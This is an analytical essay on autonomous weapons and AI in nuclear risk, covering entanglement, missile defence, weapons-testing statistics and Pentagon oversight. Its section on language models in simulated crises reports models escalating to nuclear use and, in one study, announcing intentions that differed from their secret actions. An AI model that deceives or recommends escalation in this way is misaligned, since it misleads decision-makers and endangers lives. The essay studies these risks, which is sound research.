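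Critics mostly accept the rule but doubt that it covers the most likely route to nuclear war. A conventional drone might destroy a launcher that happened to carry a nuclear missile, or software might wrongly report that an enemy was preparing to fire its missiles when it was only hiding them. The president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but in a crisis that conventional AI had helped to cause.

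Specialists call the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces "entanglement". *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes several forms. Some satellites serve both forces, some missiles can carry either type of warhead, some bases host both kinds of unit, and conventional weapons increasingly threaten nuclear ones. All of this was true before modern AI reached the battlefield, so the question is how much autonomy adds to the overlap.

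### Satellites with two jobs

American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missile launches and also trigger the defences that shoot down conventional ballistic missiles. An article in War on the Rocks points out that China or Russia could therefore have an ordinary military reason to attack the satellites. If American interceptors were stopping most of the conventional missiles that China fired at bases in Japan, blinding the satellites would help the next salvo get through.

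In Washington, the same attack could look like an attempt to hide a nuclear launch, a mistake Acton (2018) called "misinterpreted warning". He also described a second danger, the "damage-limitation window". If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it could, and it needs satellites to find mobile launchers. As those satellites failed, officials might conclude that they had to strike soon or lose the chance. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review threatened nuclear retaliation for attacks on warning and command systems.

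Conventional and nuclear forces also share communications satellites. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites relay jam-resistant messages for both, and the U.S. Space Force says commanders can use them at every level of conflict, including general nuclear war. An enemy who jams them to isolate an army division may also be jamming one of the president's links to the nuclear forces.

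The Space Force is separating these two jobs. It first planned a single replacement for both, but the 2021 budget split the programme in two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Modernization* (2020). In July 2025 the service gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract to build the first two satellites for the nuclear mission. It expects the new system to begin operating by 2032, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites*.

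Warning sensors are moving in the opposite direction. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking for 2026, and counted on another $9.4 billion from the previous year's reconciliation law. The Nautilus Institute's *For Better or for Worse* warned that satellites that can also track hypersonic gliders are more useful in a conventional war, and so more likely to be attacked.

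Using more satellites may compensate for this. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, as head of the Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400. Losing ten out of 400 should alarm a president much less than losing one of a handful, so spreading the system out is probably a good trade.

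AI adds a connection between conventional and nuclear systems on the ground. If a ship's missile defences relied on the warning software that the Defense Innovation Unit wants, engineers might retune the software after it missed a cruise missile and unknowingly change what warning officers see. Testing each version separately for each use would prevent this and cost far less than new satellites.

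### Bombers that carry both kinds of weapon

The B-52 has dropped conventional bombs in most major American wars since Vietnam, and it also carries nuclear cruise missiles. The B-21, the Air Force's new stealth bomber, will also do both jobs. The F-35A fighter has been approved to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb since October 2023.

Some autonomous software already serves both conventional and nuclear missions. The F-35A's software for avoiding crashes into the ground is just as useful when the aircraft is carrying a nuclear bomb. Software that recognises threats, plans routes or matches images to targets raises harder questions.

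The Air Force separately certifies the hardware and software that connect to a nuclear weapon, mainly to prevent accidental or unauthorised arming and release. The weapon also needs a code from higher authority before it will arm. Software approved for conventional missions is therefore very unlikely to release a nuclear weapon by itself, but it could still change how a nuclear mission unfolds. For example, a route planner might avoid air defences by crossing a neutral country. On a conventional raid this might cause a diplomatic complaint, but on a nuclear mission it could bring the bomber towards the radars of an uninvolved nuclear power. Little is public about whether crews switch off such software before a nuclear mission.

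The Air Force has been wary of uncrewed aircraft with nuclear weapons. Its 2009 long-term plan for uncrewed aircraft warned that nuclear strike might not be feasible without new safeguards, and might remain off limits even then. General Robin Rand, who commanded the bombers and land-based missiles, told Congress in 2016 that he liked having a person in the loop, particularly for aircraft with a nuclear role. The Air Force has described the B-21 as capable of flying with or without a crew, but plans to fly it with a crew at first.

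These are preferences and plans, which officials could change. None of the US texts on nuclear AI requires a crew aboard the aircraft, so an operator on the ground who sent the release command could count as the human in the loop.

The practical difficulty with an uncrewed nuclear bomber is its radio link. A president can recall a bomber until it releases its weapons, which is an advantage over a ballistic missile. If an uncrewed bomber turned back whenever it lost contact, an enemy could stop it by jamming the link, and if it flew on, nobody could recall it. A nuclear cruise missile cannot be recalled either, but crews launch it only after the president has decided to use it. An uncrewed bomber on patrol would be carrying its weapons before any such decision. Russia seems willing to accept some of this risk with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed torpedo that it is developing.

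### Looking for launchers and submarines

Russia and China protect many of their nuclear missiles by moving them on trucks or hiding them in submarines. The Pentagon has conventional reasons to hunt for both, because similar trucks fire conventional missiles and other submarines could attack American ships.

According to Acton and colleagues, some Chinese missiles have nuclear and conventional versions that look alike, and the DF-26 reportedly has a single version that accepts either warhead. Better image recognition can't solve this problem, because the difference is inside the missile. A drone could correctly identify every DF-26 launcher and still be unable to distinguish the nuclear ones.

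AI may nevertheless make the launchers much easier to find. If satellites photograph a region once an hour, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres by the time of the next photograph. If satellites and drones together photograph it every five minutes, that area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. People could not examine that many pictures quickly enough, but software might. Tunnels, decoys and bad weather would still protect some launchers, though Chinese or Russian leaders might doubt that they would protect enough.

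Submarines are harder to find, because radio waves and light travel poorly through seawater and searchers depend mostly on sound. Nobody has shown publicly that AI has made missile submarines easy to track in the open ocean. It is much easier to wait outside a port and follow a submarine as it leaves. The Pentagon's research agency built a crewless ship, Sea Hunter, to test trailing quiet diesel submarines for long periods. China keeps its missile submarines mainly at one base on the island of Hainan, so a few crewless ships like Sea Hunter could worry Beijing a great deal.

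Acton and colleagues note that an adversary may be unable to tell whether a search is for attack submarines, missile submarines or both. They expect commanders to use uncrewed underwater vehicles more aggressively because no crew is at risk.

The lack of a crew can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. A Chinese captain who sank a drone trailing a submarine would kill nobody, and Washington could let the matter drop more easily than if it had lost a destroyer. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the drone is doing. Sinking a drone is a low-risk way to protest against being followed, but destroying one doesn't undo the damage if it has already destroyed a nuclear launcher.

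### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole country, later named Golden Dome. Earlier national defences were meant mainly to stop small attacks, such as one from North Korea. Golden Dome is also meant to counter Russian and Chinese missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile while its engines were still burning.

The interceptor has to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, which leaves very little time for a person to approve the shot. Suppose, for illustration, that the engines burn for 180 seconds and satellites take 45 seconds to detect the missile and calculate its path. An interceptor that travels at 5 kilometres a second then has 135 seconds, so it can reach a missile up to 675 kilometres away. If an officer takes 30 seconds to approve the launch, the range falls to 525 kilometres and each interceptor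 covers about 40% less area. Restoring the coverage would take about two-thirds more interceptors, so engineers will want software to fire without waiting for approval.

US nuclear rules wouldn't prevent this, because the interceptor carries no nuclear warhead. Directive 3000.09 would probably require senior review, since its exemption for supervised defences of crewed ships and bases is unlikely to cover an interceptor high above another country. Officials could well approve it, because hesitation might lead to a city's destruction.

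The main danger is firing at the wrong rocket. Countries launch satellites several times a week, and an interceptor that hit a Russian rocket could kill its crew or destroy a new warning satellite. Commanders could reduce the risk by enabling automatic fire only after a person had declared an alert, and only against launches from known missile fields or submarine patrol areas. A person would then make the important judgment before the rocket launched.

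The shield could also push an opponent towards nuclear use even if it never fired by mistake. Acton and colleagues report that China and Russia fear that the United States could strike their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, then use missile defences to stop the few nuclear weapons left. Missile interceptors can also attack satellites. Supporters can argue that the shield would give an American president a reason to wait instead of launching on a warning, which is plausible for an attack by a few missiles. But against hundreds of Russian warheads, no president could count on it to stop nearly all of them, so the pressure to decide quickly would remain.

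### A drone raid that looks like the start of a nuclear attack

Suppose the United States and China are in the second week of a conventional war over Taiwan. China is firing DF-26 missiles with conventional warheads at the American base on Guam. The US president has approved strikes on missile units in mainland China, so a US commander sends 60 drones to search a valley for the launchers. The drones select their own targets, but they have passed senior review and the launchers are lawful targets.

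The drones destroy nine launchers. The software has correctly identified all nine as DF-26s, but three belong to a unit that was holding nuclear warheads in reserve.

On the same day, underwater drones protecting American aircraft carriers are following submarines out of Hainan, including a missile submarine. An American cyber unit has cut a communications line to the conventional missile brigades, not knowing that nuclear units also use it. Three commanders ordered these operations for separate reasons, but in Beijing they look like one plan to find China's nuclear forces, cut them off and destroy them.

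China's leaders keep their country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They order the remaining nuclear launchers to leave their garrisons with warheads fitted, so that some will survive. They also jam American warning satellites, partly to help their conventional missiles get past the defences on Guam.

American software that monitors missile bases detects the largest dispersal on record and rates it as consistent with preparations to launch. The rating is reasonable, because an army does many of the same things whether it is preparing to fire or to survive an attack. At the same time, warning officers see the satellites failing. They tell the president that they have detected no launch but cannot rule out that one is coming.

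The president might wait, threaten China or order an attack on the launchers. Even an attack would comply with the nuclear policy texts, including the broad 2022 version, because officers judged the warning, the president made the decision and crews would carry it out.

People could have interrupted this sequence earlier. Planners could have kept the drones away from any launcher that might be nuclear, though the attacks on Guam would then have continued. Strategic Command could have reviewed the raid, the underwater operation and the cyberattack together. A message to Beijing might also have helped if Chinese officials had believed it.

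Crewed bombers would have destroyed the same nine launchers, because a pilot can't see what kind of warhead a missile carries either. Autonomy speeds up this existing danger because it lets forces find more launchers in a day and run more operations at once, with fewer people in a position to notice how those operations look together. In a crisis that unfolds over hours, the added speed could be decisive.

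### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun testing how AI behaves in such crises by having language models run simulated governments. The results matter for planning software, which might recommend escalating a conventional war long before anyone considers a nuclear launch.

In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios. All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even when no conflict had begun. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of actions by the four models trained to be safe and follow instructions, and about 7% of actions by a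 version of GPT-4 without that training.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the president in a Taiwan Strait crisis in which an AI-enabled weapon misfires and kills Chinese militia members. They then had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. Depending on the model, the simulated teams chose 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were also more inclined to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a good reason not to treat such simulations as substitutes for people.

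In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the study that attracted the most attention, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other or themselves, over 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

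In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Some of the higher levels are only threats, so a game can count toward the 95% without a nuclear explosion. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

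In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely escalated as far as a limited nuclear strike and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated that far every time and won three-quarters of its games. An evaluation without time pressure could therefore mislead a military that planned to use the model in wartime.

But Payne's game encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and strategic threats had their full effect only after a player had crossed the nuclear threshold. In one scenario, the players were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne had no human players for comparison, and acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently. The results show that these models would cross the nuclear threshold in a game that rewarded it, but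 not how often they would recommend doing so to a real general.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data on language models, not on how leaders would behave. They find the escalation unsurprising because the models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which dwells on threats and resolve, and from public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it. If it is right, it is worrying for planning software, because officers would be getting advice based on earlier governments' bluffs.

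Other tests had less alarming results. In a single Taiwan Strait game, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found that the AI team played defensively while the human team consistently escalated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. When researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

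The wording of the question can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs but only 17% of the Japanese ones. Several other models launched nearly every time in any language. A staff officer should therefore not treat a single answer from any of these models as an assessment of a crisis.

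### An old danger and a narrow rule

Defenders of a narrow rule can point out that conventional forces encountered nuclear ones by accident long before AI. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

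Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, go further and question how dangerous entanglement is. They argue that militaries have often used dual-capable weapons without causing a nuclear war, and that the fear that leaders would "use it or lose it" when their nuclear weapons are threatened rests on false logic. They are right that a country about to lose some of its nuclear weapons gains little by firing them at an opponent who can retaliate with many more. But much of the historical record comes from wars against countries such as Iraq and Afghanistan, which had no nuclear weapons to lose.

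Ukraine provides a better test. In May 2024 its drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and a year later its Operation Spiderweb destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. This is the best real-world evidence against the Taiwan scenario, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to think that either attack was preparation for a nuclear strike. It would have had more reason to think so if the United States had launched the drones.

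The strongest argument for the narrow rule is that governments will accept it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association quotes India's foreign secretary saying so in February 2026. Russia rejects "meaningful human control" as a term for international agreements, but told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

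A treaty on entanglement would require much more. China would have to reveal which of its missiles were nuclear, and Acton and colleagues suspect that it prefers ambiguity because this may deter attacks on its conventional missiles. They consider unilateral steps the only realistic approach while political relations are so poor.

That is a good reason to agree on the narrow rule first, but it doesn't justify treating conventional autonomy as a separate subject. The United States could take a useful step alone. Directive 3000.09's list of checks for senior review omits the risk of hitting an opponent's nuclear forces by mistake. The Pentagon could add that check and require Strategic Command's agreement before an autonomous weapon may search for any type of target that includes nuclear launchers, missile submarines or their command posts. This would slow some conventional attacks but would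 not affect most uses of drones.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The critics' case is strongest if opponents would react differently to a drone raid than to the same raid by crewed aircraft. Researchers could test this by having teams of officers and officials play the Chinese side in the Taiwan scenario, telling half the teams that pilots had chosen the targets and the other half that software had. If the second group put its nuclear forces on alert more often, autonomy itself would be adding to the danger. If the groups behaved alike, the Pentagon should worry more about which targets it attacks than about whether pilots or software choose them.

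The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues offers some tentative evidence. They varied the AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training, and neither had a measurable effect on what the human experts recommended, though China's behaviour did. But the experts played the side that owned the weapon, and the side under attack may see things differently.

A second experiment could give half the teams advice from a language model. Planners would use models as advisers, but most existing studies test models alone. Jensen and colleagues also recommend studying how people and models work together. If teams with a model made more nuclear threats than teams without one, the case for limiting AI in conventional planning would be much stronger.

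The government already has, or could collect, some of the other evidence. It could measure in tests how often targeting software sends a drone towards a nuclear launcher, report whether the Air Force isolates conventional software on nuclear missions, and disclose when Golden Dome's interceptors may fire without approval. Congress could ask for all of this in the annual report on autonomous weapons, in a classified annex if necessary. Intelligence on what Russian leaders said to each other after the attacks on the Armavir radar and the bombers would be more valuable, because it concerns real decisions.

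## Can autonomous weapons be tested well enough to be trusted with targets?

A commander who sends drones into a valley to find missile launchers relies on their software to attack the launchers and leave the fuel lorries alone. Directive 3000.09 bases that trust on testing, and officials may field a weapon once realistic trials give them "sufficient confidence" in it. Defenders of the directive, such as Michael Horowitz, consider this a serious safeguard because commanders have little use for a weapon they can't rely on.

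Critics accept that testing is necessary but doubt that results from a test range carry over to war, where the ground is unfamiliar, civilians turn up unexpectedly and the enemy is trying to fool the software. Part of the disagreement is about how many trials are enough, which can be calculated. The rest depends on how well tests have predicted combat, and there is little public evidence on that.

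### The rule of three

If testers fly a drone past 3,000 vehicles and it never picks a wrong target, its failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up yet. Testers need to know the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce such a clean record.

If a weapon fails in each trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. After 300 clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the weapon fails less than once in 100 attempts. Showing with the same confidence that it makes fewer than one wrongful engagement in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

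If the weapon makes one wrongful engagement during testing, testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim, and if it makes two, they need about 6,300. Even a drone with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. The target of one in 1,000 is also not especially demanding, since an army that launched 10,000 drones with that error rate could expect ten wrongful attacks.

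The Pentagon could afford 3,000 trials. Using up 3,000 LUCAS drones would cost $60 million to $150 million, and testers could avoid most of that by putting the drone's camera and software on a reusable aircraft and recording which vehicles the drone would have attacked.

But the trials have to be independent. If testers make 100 passes over each of 30 vehicles, and the software's mistakes depend mainly on the vehicle and its surroundings, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials. A clean record would then show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The range also needs buses, tractors and ambulances as well as tanks, because even 3,000 flights over empty desert would give the drone nothing to misidentify.

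### Why the count starts again

The upper bound on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the test, so three thousand trials without a failure in Nevada in June are weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a Baltic forest in January.

An enemy is harder to test for than the weather because an enemy looks for failures. Software might mistake a bus for a launcher once in 1,000 times because of an unusual pattern of shadows. But if the enemy discovers that a certain kind of netting hides a launcher completely, it will soon put that netting on every launcher, and a rare failure will become routine.

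Software updates raise a similar problem, because retraining an image-recognition model changes its internal values throughout, and a version that corrects one mistake may introduce another. A company that updates its drones every three weeks produces about 17 versions a year, and testing each from scratch would take 51,000 trials in total. Testers can instead replay old recordings through each new version and catch many of its new mistakes overnight, but the recordings contain only the tricks the enemy has already tried. The quick reprogramming that the Department of Defense requires is sensible, but each correction makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant.

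These problems are much smaller for a weapon with a narrow task. A munition that attacks one type of military radar encounters a limited range of signals, and testers can cover most of them. A drone that looks for trucks could encounter almost anything. Testing can justify trusting the munition, but it can at best justify using the drone in a particular place for a limited time.

Nuclear decisions are the extreme case because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to test a system against. If a government would accept one wrongful launch in 100,000 years, it would need 300,000 years of operation without one to be 95% confident that the system met that standard. Simulations could provide enough trials, but they would cover only the kinds of crisis that someone had thought to simulate.

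### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of an automated weapon choosing the wrong targets comes from the invasion of Iraq. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The classification criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, rather than just any that Iraq had, and the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

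The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, which answers a coded radio query, also had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could see little of the wider air picture. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

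Testers could have checked for each of these faults separately, but it is hard to imagine a test plan that would have combined them all. The computer followed its criteria and the crew followed their rules of engagement, so the system did roughly what its designers had intended.

In early April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Army researcher Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

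The same record looks excellent when measured per friendly flight, but the error rate was still too high because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, so batteries may have had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000, and testers would have needed some 60,000 trials without an error to show a rate that low.

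A drone hunting for launchers has the same problem. If it mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, and passes 2,000 lorries for every launcher it finds, it will hit an average of two lorries per launcher. A commander can therefore learn little from a failure rate without an estimate of how many harmless objects the weapon will encounter.

The inquiries also weaken the critics' case in one respect, because tests had found the main problems. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets, but software upgrades did not fully correct this and crew training did not include the warnings. The Defense Science Board was not surprised that the friend-or-foe system worked badly, since it had done so in many exercises, but was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In these cases the tests predicted the problems in battle well enough, but the Army failed to act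 on the results.

The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas did any damage. It recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require better-trained operators. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing said that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had eroded officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

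### Drone boats that stopped, and one that didn't

Several American tests of autonomous systems went wrong in 2025. Reuters reported that during a Navy trial off California in July, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error.

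The Wall Street Journal reported another failure that May, when more than a dozen drone boats running software from Anduril stopped responding to commands and sat idle in the water. It also reported that a test of the company's counter-drone interceptor started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon. Anduril said that such failures are a normal part of development.

The company has a point, because tests are meant to find faults, and stopping is often the safest response when a boat malfunctions. None of these reported failures involved choosing a wrong target, but they show that the systems had trouble with navigation and communications, which are generally easier to test than target recognition. An operator also can't call off a boat that doesn't respond to commands, so these faults matter for any weapon whose safety depends on an operator being able to stop it.

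### Recognising a tank in the snow

Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures and tends to do well on new pictures that resemble them. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that had learned to find missiles in images taken from one angle. On images from another angle, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Such overconfidence is especially dangerous in a weapon, because a rule such as "attack only when 90% sure" would not have blocked the program's errors.

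The best public figures on how weather affects target recognition come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which shared them with Bloomberg in 2024. The corps' analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images, did so about 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow.

Deception can be cheap. In 2023 Russia laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. An official at US Central Command later explained that the tyres made it hard for image-matching software to recognise the aircraft. Ukraine has used wooden copies of rocket launchers to draw expensive Russian missiles, which shows that simple decoys also work on people.

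These results are old by AI standards. Current models recognise images far better than those of 2021 or 2024, and a newer Maven may handle snow well, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published comparable figures for 2025 or 2026. Academic researchers test recognition software against fog, snow and printed patterns, but mostly on photographs of ordinary cars and pedestrians. The Ukrainian success rates for drones that steer themselves don't show how well software chooses targets, because a pilot had already chosen the target in those attacks.

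### Human crews also make mistakes

Defenders of autonomous weapons say the weapons should be compared with human crews, who make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. Both aviators survived. The Defense Science Board's review of Patriot included an incident in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that the pilot took for an enemy one.

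This reply is persuasive against anyone who wants machines to be perfect, but it doesn't show that machines make fewer mistakes than people. The cases don't give comparable error rates, because nobody knows how many airliners other cruisers correctly left alone, or how Patriot's software would have performed in the same situations.

The Army's figures for Maven allow a fairer comparison, since they cover analysts and software doing the same task. The analysts did better, at least in 2024. But the figures measure how often the analysts and the software recognised tanks, not how often they mistook other things for tanks. If the software labels a tractor as a tank, the driver may be killed, whereas a missed tank is a lost opportunity.

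A proper test would give people and software the same images, the same information and the same few seconds to decide. The test can be small if mistakes are common. If people got 16% wrong and the software 10%, about 500 images for each would probably be enough to detect the difference. Comparing error rates of around one in 1,000 would take many thousands of images.

Average error rates would still not show whether many weapons make the same mistake at once. One operator may mistake a certain type of tractor for a tank when the next would not, but a thousand drones with the same software would all make that mistake. A commander might therefore reasonably want a lower error rate from the software than from the crews it replaces.

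### The office that checks the tests

The military services mostly test their own weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides the Pentagon's independent check and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the director's office approves operational test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list. It also evaluates whether the autonomous weapons on the list have met the testing standard. Weapons not on the list must still be tested, but the office does not evaluate them.

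In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 126 to 30, though staffing had recovered to 45 by that September. He considered much of the office's work redundant and thought it slowed delivery of the best weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office closed a directorate that handled emerging technologies, and that its staff described gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

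The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. In February 2026 it included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, which staff feared the military services could use to avoid realistic tests.

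The auditors identified a risk but no faulty weapon that had reached troops. An overloaded official working outside their field is less likely to notice when 3,000 trials are really 100 passes over each of 30 vehicles.

Because of the cuts, the office's staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a contractor's work stopped, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). A defence official said the office removed the reports because foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is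 reasonable for future reports, but removing old ones does little good because foreign governments have had years to download them.

The Pentagon can field weapons faster without reducing scrutiny. Involving testers early, for example, helps developers find problems while they are still cheap to fix. But auditors reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for most weapons spending largely left out this and other good practices. By the following August, the department had not carried out any of the auditors' 13 recommendations, according to Warren and Norcross.

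### Shorter reviews for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of systems that stop hostile drones. Officials must now treat a delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a corrected copy dated 5 November, Hegseth told them to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

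The services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. Officials must use relevant test results from other parts of the government, and must issue interim approvals when testing suggests a low or manageable risk. A refusal needs a signed explanation. The Pentagon's press release, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memorandum does not change the rules for using these systems or allow compromises to public safety.

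Much of this is statistically sound. If three services each run 1,000 clean trials of the same system in similar conditions, together they have the 3,000 they need. The danger is treating conditions as similar when they aren't. An interceptor that worked perfectly at a desert base may be moved to a base near a busy airport, where it faces the same kind of drone but with airliners in view. The Patriot record suggests that officials should count such a move as a material change, even if nobody has altered the interceptor.

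The other reviews matter more for these weapons than for most, because supervised counter-drone defences skip senior review. Many of the systems are sensors or jammers and their targets carry no people, so taking some risk is more reasonable here than with a drone that hunts for trucks. But an official who refuses a request has to defend the refusal in writing to a task force whose job is to remove delays, which gives cautious officials a reason to approve weapons they doubt.

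### Numbers that would help

The Pentagon could publish basic test results without revealing a weapon's weaknesses. It might report that version 4 of a drone's software was tested on 3,200 vehicles, 800 of them civilian, and wrongly selected two of the civilian ones as targets. Anyone could then calculate that the failure rate is below about 0.2% for all vehicles and 0.8% for civilian ones, but an enemy would not learn what caused the errors.

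A second set of results should come from tests in which an outside team has a month to try to deceive the software. If the failure rate were barely higher than in ordinary trials, critics would have less reason to think that testing can't account for an adaptive enemy. If it were ten times as high, the ordinary trials would be a poor guide to how the weapon would perform in war.

The most useful evidence would come from comparing predictions with combat results. Officials could record the failure rate they expected before fielding a weapon, and investigators could then examine every strike in its first months. If the expected rate was one in 1,000, then 1,000 strikes should produce about one wrongful attack. Ten wrongful attacks would mean that the tests had missed something important. The incident repository that the Senate committee wants would collect some of this information, but it would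 also need to include the number of strikes that went well.

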